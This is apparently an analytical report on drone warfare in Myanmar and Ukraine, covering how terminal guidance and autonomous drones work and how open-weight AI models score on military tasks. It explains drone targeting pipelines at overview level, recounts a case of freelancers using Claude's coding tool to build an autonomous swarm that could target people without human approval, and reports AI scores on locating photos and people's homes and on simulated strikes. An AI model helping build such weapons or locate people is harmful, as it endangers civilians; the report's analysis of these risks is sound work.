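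Before the coup, people in Myanmar used Chinese agricultural drones to spray crops. These large multi-rotor aircraft can lift much more than a camera drone, and they became the resistance's main bombers. Fighters also bought small DJI quadcopters for scouting. According to Arnold, they ordered from ordinary retail websites and brought the goods over the Thai or Chinese border without much trouble.

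Some groups later built their own aircraft from parts, which let them fly farther and carry heavier loads. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) describes a unit led by a former long-distance bus driver that learned from videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and found several components on regional shopping sites. Other groups 3D-printed frames and spare parts because replacements could take months to arrive through the jungle. One fixed-wing design, inspired by Ukrainian drones, cost about $5,000 to build. An IT engineer who leads a drone unit of about 60 people said in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) that the simplest exploding drones cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Donations from Myanmar people living abroad helped pay for this work.

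The groups also taught each other. *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by the conflict-monitoring organization ACLED, describes one group, Shar Htoo Waw, that trains drone crews and supplies them with materials.

Nobody could take these skills away from the fighters, but the aircraft and most of the parts still had to cross borders that other people controlled.

### An air force for groups without aircraft

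ACLED dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021, in Pale township in the central region of Sagaing. Until then, the militias could ambush a convoy but had little that could hurt soldiers inside a fortified outpost. Drones let them watch an outpost from above and drop explosives into it. Groups that had run out of ammunition sometimes flew unarmed drones over bunkers to frighten the soldiers inside. Videos of attacks encouraged others to join in and helped raise money. Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report, told DW that the militias' skill with drones also helped win them the respect and cooperation of the better-armed ethnic armies.

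The army was slow to respond. It had used drones since 2014 and owned some Chinese military models, but its commanders had jets and saw little need for cheap commercial drones. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict this delay in a force with well-established methods.

Resistance drones had their greatest effect in Operation 1027, an offensive that began on October 27, 2023. Three ethnic armies known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance attacked in northern Shan State, on the Chinese border, after months of buying drones in bulk from Chinese sellers. They sent many drones at once against fortified bases and followed with infantry. Arnold estimates that the drones dropped more than 20,000 bombs. The junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, gave a figure of over 25,000, according to Reuters. He may have had reason to inflate the number to explain his army's defeat, but it is close to Arnold's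 estimate.

Resistance groups elsewhere then went on the attack, and in the first eight months of 2024 they took nearly a hundred towns. By the end of that year, the BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21 percent of the country. Drones were one of several reasons. Three years of war had worn the army down, and the alliance's armies were among the best in the country and used captured artillery against the next base. But these groups had never had bombers and had few heavy guns, so drones gave them a new ability to bombard fortified towns from the air.

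Drones did not protect the resistance from the army's aircraft. In April 2024 the resistance sent 30 drones at the national capital, Naypyidaw, and a nearby air base, its spokesperson told Janes, a defense intelligence company. The army said it shot down seven. That November, 24 drones damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories in Meiktila, but the attack took nearly a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones in trials and the attack. Arnold concludes that such raids were never frequent enough to keep the jets on the ground. ACLED counted 197 military airstrikes in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024, and 1,134 in 2025.

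### What ACLED counts

ACLED counts "air/drone strike events" rather than individual strikes, so five drone attacks on the same place on the same day count as one event. If drones strike during a ground battle, ACLED records the battle and no separate drone event.

ACLED's counting method explains why its total for the resistance from December 2021 to mid-2025 is only a little over 2,100 events, at more than 600 locations, even though one offensive could involve 20,000 bombs. The total mainly covers attacks outside battles, so it leaves out much of the fighting in which drones helped the resistance most. *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), an analysis of ACLED data by the Burmese news organization DVB, notes that reports from remote areas are also incomplete.

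ACLED ranked Myanmar third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. Arnold uses ACLED's figures but counts Russia and Ukraine as one theater of war, which puts Myanmar second. Both rankings date from mid-2025, and neither means that the war came close in scale to Ukraine's, which has hundreds of thousands of confirmed drone hits a year.

ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance in January 2024 and five or six by the army, according to DW. Resistance strikes then fell sharply. In February 2025 the army led for the first time, with nearly 50 events, compared with fewer than 40 by the resistance.

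### Why the balance turned

The resistance's count fell by more than two-thirds in those 13 months, while the army's rose at least eightfold, and the two changes need separate explanations.

Large drone purchases help explain the army's rise. After Operation 1027, the army began to copy the resistance. Arnold reports that it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and in July set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train its field units. Chinese specialists helped its factories make drones and bombs, and Russia supplied surveillance drones. Some of the army's improvised drones closely matched resistance designs, though ACLED notes that both sides may have drawn on the same outside sources.

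The army also obtained Western parts despite sanctions. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) traced European anti-jamming modules in army drones to a company on the China-Myanmar border. The company had promised in writing that the modules would not be used for military purposes, but it diverted them within weeks of receiving them.

The resistance's decline has several possible causes, and the dates help to separate them.

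**Chinese supply limits** probably made it harder for the resistance to recover, but they came too late to start the decline. The junta asked Beijing in September 2024 to stop drones and parts from reaching the resistance, and Arnold dates the clampdown to that November, when resistance strikes had already been falling for most of a year. An agricultural drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025, partly because of the export limits. China had also closed some border crossings, which forced smugglers onto more expensive routes, and Myanmar's currency had lost value. Zachary Abuza, a professor at the National War College in Washington, told DW that China had slowed the trade but not stopped it, because buyers could still search the electronics malls of southern China for parts.

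**Jammers** fit the dates better. During 2024 the army distributed large numbers of better Russian and Chinese jammers, and by mid-2025 it had them at almost all its major bases. They had a range of up to a kilometer and could block more radio channels than most resistance drones could use. One small group in Sagaing told ACLED that it went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. Better-equipped groups, such as the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) in the north, could overcome the jamming. Ukrainian and Russian crews got around it with fiber-optic drones, but Arnold found that Myanmar's resistance groups had not made a similar change even in 2025. He suggests that they had become complacent, though a shortage of money could explain it equally well.

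**Ceasefires** best explain when the decline began. DVB found that clashes fell after China intervened in early 2024, particularly in northern Shan State, where the alliance had been using its drones most heavily. Fewer offensives would have meant fewer bombs dropped. But the monthly count did not recover when the alliance attacked again with many drones in mid-2024. This may be partly because ACLED would not code strikes during those battles as drone events. One of the alliance's three armies signed a ceasefire in January 2025, just before the military took the lead. Another followed in October, too late to have caused the reversal.

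A lack of money made each of these problems worse. Su Mon Thant told DW that while a resistance group tries to get two drones in three months, the army can order a thousand from China at once. With more money, the resistance could have paid the higher prices and replaced the drones it lost to jamming.

The data cannot show how much each cause contributed, because prices, jamming and ceasefires all changed within about a year and the monthly totals cover the whole country. Comparing groups supplied through Thailand with those supplied from China would help isolate the effect of Chinese limits, and comparing groups under ceasefire with those still fighting would help isolate the effect of the truces. For now, the dates suggest that ceasefires and jamming began the decline and that supply limits and lack of money kept the resistance from reversing it.

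### The army's comeback through 2026

The military regained some of its lost territory through negotiation. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* reports that one alliance army withdrew from the city of Lashio in April 2025 under a Chinese-brokered ceasefire and escorted the junta's troops in. Another agreed that October to give up the towns of Mogoke and Mongmit. The military took other towns by force, using conscripts as well as drones. In The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’*, rebel fighters described soldiers advancing one after another to replace those who had fallen.

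On May 5, 2026, the army retook its 17th town, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026). Seventeen towns is far fewer than the resistance captured in 2024. Drones can help an army take a town, but they are much less useful for controlling the countryside around it.

The army's lead in drone strikes continued into 2026. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 55 drone strike events between January 1 and February 25, of which the army carried out 40 and PDFs 12. The monitor's count is separate from ACLED's and does not continue it. The monitor found that 26 of the army's 40 strikes targeted civilians, camps for displaced people, hospitals or schools. Of the 191 people ACLED recorded as killed by army drones up to mid-2025, at least 158 were civilians. The true civilian share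 may be lower, since Su Mon Thant's interviews suggested that local media missed many deaths among resistance fighters.

Most of the army's air power still comes from crewed aircraft. Sterman (2026), in *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare*, cites National Unity Government figures of 1,459 drone strikes since 2025, compared with more than 7,500 air strikes and over 1,600 attacks by light recreational aircraft. These light aircraft include paramotors, motorized paragliders whose crews can drop bombs by hand. The army can use such slow aircraft because many resistance groups lack the weapons to shoot them down. Sterman argues that the same search for cheap firepower that spread drones can also lead an army back to piloted aircraft. Cheap civilian aircraft thus helped the richer side in Myanmar too, and it had jets to use alongside them.

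Resistance groups can still carry out damaging attacks. In February 2026 drones struck several times at Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin State in the far north. Mizzima's *Myitkyina airport targeted by FPV drones as resistance forces ramp up attacks* says a KIA-led coalition reportedly destroyed a radar station at the city's air base on February 8. Four days later the army intercepted a drone attack on the airport, but the attack still disrupted flights. On February 20 a drone damaged a passenger plane that was about to leave for Mandalay. Nobody claimed responsibility. One theory is that the drone was heading for the army's regional headquarters next to the airport when airport security shot it down.

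In September, six drones attacked Mandalay's airport, which shares its compound with an air base. The state broadcaster said security forces stopped all six and that the runways and aircraft were undamaged (Xinhua, *Airport in Myanmar's Mandalay attacked by drones*, 2026). The authorities still closed the airport, the country's second busiest, for two days (The Straits Times, *Myanmar airport shut after rebel drone attack*, 2026).

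Supply helicopters may be a better target because they are vulnerable when they hover or land, and the army, which has lost many roads, depends on them to supply isolated garrisons. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) describes drone attacks on helicopters in three regions since 2024, including one in June 2026 that reportedly destroyed an Mi-17. It cites a count of six Mi-17s damaged or destroyed in resistance attacks of all kinds since 2021. The two sides often dispute the cause of a loss. When a helicopter went down near Bhamo in May 2025, the KIA credited a drone and the junta blamed mechanical failure.

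Some resistance groups have also learned to jam drones. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, the strongest group in the western state of Rakhine, used electronic warfare to bring down Myanmar army drones around a besieged base, including large ones carrying food and ammunition to the soldiers inside. Local military sources gave this account in Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

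The army keeps finding new uses for drones. In November it began using FPVs south of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, following heavy infantry losses and stray shells that landed in Thailand, resistance officials said in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026). Because a pilot steers an FPV to its target, it is less likely than an artillery shell to land across the border.

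The army held the advantage in late 2026. It had more money for drones, better access to suppliers and an air force that the resistance could not match, but it has not won a decisive victory. On December 4, Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) described the army's stalled campaign in Rakhine. The resistance led in drone strikes for a little over three years and still holds much of the territory it took in that time.

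### Little evidence of AI

The clearest evidence of AI use concerns the army's surveillance of civilians. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) describes AI-enabled cameras, linked to identity records and biometric data, that help the military identify and track people who oppose it. Arnold reports that Chinese state-linked companies supplied cameras and facial recognition systems. Neither account mentions open-weight models. Arnold's study describes no use of AI in either side's drones, and ACLED's 2025 report does not mention AI.

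Small uses of AI could easily go unnoticed, since a conflict database would not record a fighter asking a chatbot to translate a manual or fix code. But the resistance started building its drone units in 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available, and learned from online videos and from engineers who had joined the fight.

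## Software that guides a drone when its radio link is jammed

Myanmar's resistance lost many of its drones to jamming, which is also one of the main reasons FPV drones miss in Ukraine. A jammer near the target drowns out the pilot's signal in the last seconds of the flight, when steering matters most. With terminal guidance, a small onboard computer steers the drone for those seconds, so it doesn't need a fiber-optic cable. If this works as its makers claim, a poor army could get past a rich army's jammers for $100 or less per drone.

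### From camera picture to steering command

The software detects a target, tracks it and steers toward it, repeating the cycle many times a second.

Detection means finding the target in the picture. A vision model scans a frame and draws a box around each object it recognizes, with a label such as "truck" and a score for how good the match is. In the simplest systems, the pilot watches the video instead, marks the target and flips a switch.

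Tracking means finding the same object in the next frame. The software compares the patch of pixels inside the box with the new picture and moves the box to the best match. At 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers a little under a meter between frames, so the target shifts only slightly and is easy to match as long as it stands out from the background.

The software converts the box's position into a flight command. If the box is left of the drone's heading, the autopilot turns the drone left until the two line up. It keeps correcting for wind and the target's movement until impact.

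A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a module that guides a drone when its radio link is jammed, for about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Once the pilot selects a target, such as a truck, and switches the module on, one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. A rival system, the VGI-9, also has a "cruise control" that holds altitude, speed and direction, so a drone can fly through a jammed area and still be usable on the other side.

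With these systems, a person decides what to attack and when to hand over control. While the radio link lasts, the pilot can also adjust the aim, for instance toward thinner armor. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. If the software also detects targets, no one needs to be involved after launch. Both arrangements can use the same camera and chip, so outsiders cannot easily tell who, if anyone, chose a target.

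### Where guidance fails

A simple tracker follows visual contrast and cannot identify its target. It can lose a gray vehicle against a gray treeline, and fog, snow and darkness make this more likely. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

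Distance is also a limit, because the drone has to lock on to its target before it enters the jammed area. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 meters, well short of the 1 kilometer that CSIS gives as the average recognition range in combat. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters, and called the technology "raw". Myanmar's army has jammers with a range of up to a kilometer, so even the CSIS figure would leave its opponents no margin. Larger jammers along the front can cut the link before any target comes into view, and guidance for the last stretch cannot help then.

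Sources disagree on whether these systems can hit moving targets. Ukrainian companies told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles traveling at 64 or even 80 km/h. The manufacturer in Stepanenko's report said homing on moving targets was still a problem, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The figures given to CSIS probably describe what the systems can do in good conditions.

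Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS says good recognition models can spot some fakes that people miss, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the fakes improve.

Telling friend from foe is even harder. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and ordinary pickup trucks, so the image may not show which side a vehicle belongs to. A pilot can also consider, for example, which direction the vehicle came from or where friendly units are that day. Software that selects its own targets has only the image and perhaps a rule that everything beyond a certain line is hostile.

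### What is free and what is for sale

Most of the components come from civilian sources. Detection models such as YOLO are free, and so is the ArduPilot flight software. ZIR, a Ukrainian company whose guidance kit is about the size of a bar of soap, builds on ArduPilot and trained its recognition model on openly available data. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* markets the company's Jetson chips for that purpose.

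The American company Skydio first developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that filmed athletes. The Russian manufacturer ZALA has software that looks for wildfires and faults in energy infrastructure, and CSIS thinks the same software helps guide its Lancet attack drones.

Navigating by pictures is also an old idea. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), in a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, point out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles matched camera images to stored ones in the 1980s. A military no longer needs a cruise missile program to do this. Ukraine's long-range drones now do something similar with a camera, a small computer and satellite pictures to cross a 60-kilometer belt of jamming along the border.

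Combining the components still takes skill. ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its kit to a new type of drone. Soldiers can then learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV by hand takes long practice. The shorter training could matter more to a weaker side than the hit rate, because that side loses trained pilots and cannot quickly replace them.

### How much guidance improves the odds

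The most widely repeated figures, from CSIS's 2025 report on Ukraine, put the success rate of ordinary drones at 10 to 20 percent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 percent, so that crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial. People from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance systems.

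CSIS's starting success rate also looks low. RUSI put the rate for unguided FPVs at 20 to 40 percent, and GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit 30 to 50 percent of the time. If the true rate without guidance is 40 percent, guidance roughly doubles it, compared with the three- or fourfold increase in CSIS's figures.

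In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of its drone purchases. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted to raise that share to half in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

National hit counts suggest that fewer than half of Ukraine's drones had guidance software in 2025, or that the software works less well than the interviews imply. If a million drones, half the total, had succeeded 70 percent of the time, the overall rate would have been at least 35 percent, even if every other drone had missed. Ukraine's confirmed hits in 2025 imply a rate of only about 18 to 34 percent, though these counts are rough.

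Stepanenko's June 2025 report found that neither army had yet used AI drones at scale. Both had trouble with machine vision and had turned to fiber-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked. Guidance software worked better on long-range fixed-wing drones than on the quadcopters that make up most of the FPV fleet.

Russia then put basic homing software on the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that initially cost about $300. By April 2026, according to CSIS, every mass-produced version came with it. The software follows whatever high-contrast moving object the operator has locked onto, without identifying it as a tank or truck, and continues the attack if the link fails. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each.

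### The cost of a hit with guidance

The earlier formula also gives the cost of disabling an armored vehicle when the drone has a guidance module. It divides the drone's unit cost by the chance that the drone reaches the vehicle multiplied by the chance that it disables the vehicle on arrival. With the module, the drone costs $450 to $500. We still assume a one-half chance of disabling the vehicle on arrival unless the table shows otherwise.

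| Case | Chance of arriving | Cost per disabled vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 20–40% | $2,000–$4,000 |
| Guidance, at CSIS's rate | 70–80% | about $1,130–$1,430 |
| Guidance, with a modest gain | 40–50% | $1,800–$2,500 |
| Guidance at CSIS's rate, but half as likely to disable | 70–80% | $2,250–$2,860 |

The last row matters because the guidance is not very precise. Ukrainian crews expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so the drone may strike the side of a tank instead of the weak spot a skilled pilot would choose. If this halves the chance of disabling the vehicle, much of the saving disappears.

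Even so, a cheap module easily pays for itself. On a $400 drone, a $100 module lowers the cost per hit if it improves the success rate by more than a quarter, for example from 30 percent to anything above 37.5 percent. The case for a cheap module therefore doesn't depend on CSIS's figures being right. But a more powerful computer that raises the success rate from 30 to 75 percent lowers the cost per hit only if it adds less than $600 to the price of the drone.

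### The V2U

In April 2026, CSIS judged that Russia had likely gone beyond terminal guidance and fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It is a one-way attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometers, or over 100 in a gasoline version. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a version of the free detection model.

The strongest evidence comes from V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in 2025. Those recovered in June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have intervened, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. A drone without a link cannot take orders after launch, so either its software selected the target in flight or its crew set the target beforehand.

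Evidence of how the V2U behaves is less solid. CSIS recounts an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The drones still had modems then, so an operator may have been involved. V2Us also fly in groups and have markings painted on their wings. CSIS thinks they may use these markings to recognize one another by camera, but describes this as an inference.

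Later reports make the basic claim more credible. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage of such an attack. The recognition software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read what it was meant to recognize. In early December, according to the Ukrainian news site Vlasti.net, the Financial Times reported that Russia was increasingly using drones with AI target detection against Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises President Zelensky, said that a jammed drone of this kind normally keeps searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while one with a different algorithm strikes anywhere.

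A side can field autonomous weapons early if it accepts that they will often hit the wrong thing, so these drones do not show that Russia has solved target recognition. American drones still needed significant pilot involvement in August 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, even though the United States has far more money and better chips. CSIS notes that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, and a poorer army or an armed group could make the same choice.

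### Russia moves ahead

Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using AI-powered drones, mainly because of scale (Gwara Media, 2026). By his account, Ukraine started earlier and has prototypes, but its specialists have concentrated on finding hidden equipment in reconnaissance footage. Russia "put AI on the cheapest Russian drone" and used it along the whole front, while Ukraine had no equally cheap drone to put it on.

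The adviser's account fits CSIS's findings on the Molniya, though he has a reason to stress the enemy's lead because he wants his government to move faster. His account also counts against the equalizer claim. Free detection models and commercial chips were available to both countries. Ukraine, the poorer one, used them first, but Russia then gained more from them because it could put them on a mass-produced drone sooner.

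### Freelancers and a swarm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team in Russia that used Claude, the company's closed model, to write software for an autonomous swarm of FPV attack drones. The team was much smaller than the one behind the V2U but was attempting something more ambitious. Anthropic believes they were freelancers who mixed civilian and military work. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The team claimed funding from the Russian defense ministry and two state technology programs, but Anthropic could not verify this.

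The team began in mid-May 2026 and had Claude's coding tool write and test code directly in its project files. The planned system included:

- shared memory, so that the drones could coordinate and carry on after losses
- terminal guidance by camera, including the command to detonate
- a module for locating enemy drone pilots from their radio signals
- a small language model on board to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base.

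They also rented graphics processors and trained a vision model on combat footage scraped from Ukrainian sources. The model sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian equipment on the friendly list. One of the target categories was "person", and an attack would not have required human approval.

The team got as far as loading its code onto real circuit boards of the kind a drone would carry and connecting them to a simulated flight, a standard stage of testing before real flight. Anthropic does not report that a swarm ever flew. The hardest problems in this field, such as smoke, vibration, bad light and drones that lose sight of each other, mostly appear after simulated testing. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine, with a whole industry working on the problem, had only run small experiments with swarms.

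Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended the team's access to Claude, but it could not remove code already saved on the team's computers. It could not disable the drone's onboard language model either, since that model had to run without a connection. Anthropic does not name the model, but a small open-weight one would be the obvious choice. A few freelancers could thus use a closed model for the difficult programming and a small local one for the weapon itself. They produced a prototype, so the case is better evidence that such teams can now attempt these projects than that they can finish them.

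### Speed, power and memory

A drone steered by a vision model might also carry a language model for its judgment. A small vision model can find a truck but cannot work out that the truck is an ambulance evacuating wounded soldiers, or that the mission no longer makes sense. GovAI's November 2026 study examines when general-purpose AI could supply that kind of judgment on a battlefield where links to a data center fail.

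Response time is one obstacle. A drone flying at 100 km/h travels about 56 meters in the two seconds a model might take to answer. That delay is far too long for steering into a moving vehicle, though it may be acceptable for deciding whether to turn back. GovAI found that small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle complex decisions, while the large models that can reason about context are too slow and have not proved reliable in changing conditions.

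Large models are improving fast. *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass a drone-operating test from the company Andon Labs. But GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, so a drone that depends on it needs a link that an enemy can jam.

Power and weight limit which models a drone can run onboard. CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations* explains that the best models perform enormous numbers of calculations for each answer, and that chips small enough for a drone to carry perform orders of magnitude fewer. Faster chips weigh more, cost more and use more power.

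Memory sets the hardest limit, because the whole model has to fit. A simple rule gives the space its weights take up:

**memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but this lowers its quality somewhat.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
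| 0.1 billion (a large YOLO-type vision model) | 0.2 GB | 0.05 GB |
| 3 billion (a small language model) | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

Jetson Orin modules have 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory, which must hold a model's weights and the working data it needs to run. A vision model fits on any of these modules and a small language model fits on most, but a trillion-parameter model is too large for any of them.

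GovAI estimates that it will be at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model that performs like today's best. This assumes that hardware limits stay the same and that developers keep getting the same performance out of smaller models. If today's best models need 500 gigabytes and a drone can spare 16, their size would have to halve five times in that period, or once every two and a half to seven months. These figures are only illustrative, because the developers of closed models keep the models' sizes secret.

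Until then, GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear on drones that use remote computers over a link and on small numbers of large, expensive drones. Both favor rich militaries, which can protect their links and afford the aircraft. Small, cheap drones will have narrower software, which weaker sides can already get.

### Is combat footage the scarce input?

If models, flight software and chips are easy to get, whoever has the best training images may have the advantage. Ukraine has more such images than almost anyone. Its DELTA system takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, according to CSIS. A defense ministry team called Avengers has turned part of this into what it calls a "universal military data set". Volunteers and companies do much of the labeling under common rules.

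The team also keeps a separate set of test images that show the same vehicles camouflaged, hidden in bushes or under anti-drone nets. A drone maker vetted by the ministry can ask for footage that matches its camera and flying altitude, and train a model inside the ministry's system without seeing the sensitive data. Avengers found that several small models trained this way were more accurate than one large model for everything.

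ZIR did without such an archive by training on open data, and the Russian freelancers scraped videos from the war. But the clips that armies publish tend to show clear views of successful hits, which makes them poor training data for recognizing a half-hidden vehicle in fog. Footage also goes out of date as both sides change their camouflage. The scarce resources are therefore a steady supply of recent footage from the right kind of camera and people to label it.

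Russia may be collecting its own training data. It has recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones at Ukraine in daylight, when they are less effective than at night. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that analysts see this as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. Encryption on a drone is of little use if an enemy can steal the software from the company that wrote it. Anthropic found that hackers it linked to Russian espionage had stolen the complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

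Even with its archive, Ukraine fell behind Russia in the number of AI drones at the front. Data seems to matter most for software that picks its own targets, and even there Russia has made up for weaker target recognition by accepting more mistakes.

A contrast tracker needs no combat footage, because the pilot recognizes the target and marks it. An armed group with no archive of footage, and no ministry to label one, could use this kind of guidance as it is. The group would still need someone able to fit it to its drones, and the tracker would have to lock on from outside the range of the enemy's jammers.

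## How well open-weight models do military tasks in tests

A cheap guidance module is of little use without an engineer to fit it to a drone and an analyst to find targets. Poor armies have few such people, and armed groups have even fewer. If a model that anyone can download could do a useful part of their work, it would narrow a gap that otherwise takes years of training to close. Researchers tested parts of this claim in 2026, mostly by comparing the scores of open-weight and closed models on the same tasks.

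### How far behind open-weight models are

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Most newer estimates of the gap are between three and eight months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

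Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as caught up when the closed model was no longer clearly better. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score higher. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

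The gap between open-weight and closed models is probably somewhat larger than the difference in their public test scores. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise argues that closed models are more robust than open-weight models with similar scores.

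The lag also varies by skill. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give six to seven months for October. In visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in tests using photos of half-built IKEA furniture (*Open-weight models*).

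A poor army may not be able to run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A group with one good gaming computer has to use a much smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best closed models within a year. Such a group's lag behind the best closed models may therefore be closer to a year than to three months, unless it can rent a server and stay connected to it.

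### Finding people from posts and photographs

The most detailed tests of military tasks come from the Frontier Red Team, a group at Anthropic that studies dangerous uses of AI. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) compares Kimi K3 with four of its closed models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models, and it also calls in the article for protecting democracies' advantage in chips. The article includes no scores for other companies' closed models, so "the best closed model" here means the best Claude.

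The table gives the main results for Kimi K3 and three of the Claude models. Sonnet 5 was the weakest Claude model overall.

| Test | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photo, median error | 385 km | 384 km | 181 km | 37 km |
| Photos placed within 1 km | 16.7% | 9.9% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| Locating a person's home from posts, median error | 26.4 km | 31.3 km | 21.7 km | 20.1 km |
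| Simulated drone strikes on a vehicle | 1.6% | 0.7% | 20% | 13% |
| Payload flights within 5 m, still target | 83% | 92% | nearly all | 92% |
| Payload flights within 5 m, slow-moving target | 53% | under half | 76% | 77% |
| Distance from destination after losing satellite navigation | over 100 m | over 100 m | 15–20 m | just under 30 m |

In the photo test, the models guessed, without searching the web, where 6,000 photos from Flickr were taken. Kimi K3's median error was ten times that of Mythos Preview, but an error of 37 km is as useless to a drone crew as one of 385 km. The share of photos placed within a kilometer is more informative, and by that measure Kimi K3 succeeded about 70 percent as often as Mythos Preview.

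Anthropic had no human scores for these photos, so for comparison it used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street-level images. The top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 km, and a much larger group of good players had a median error of 1,714 km. Kimi K3's error falls between the two, although the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene.

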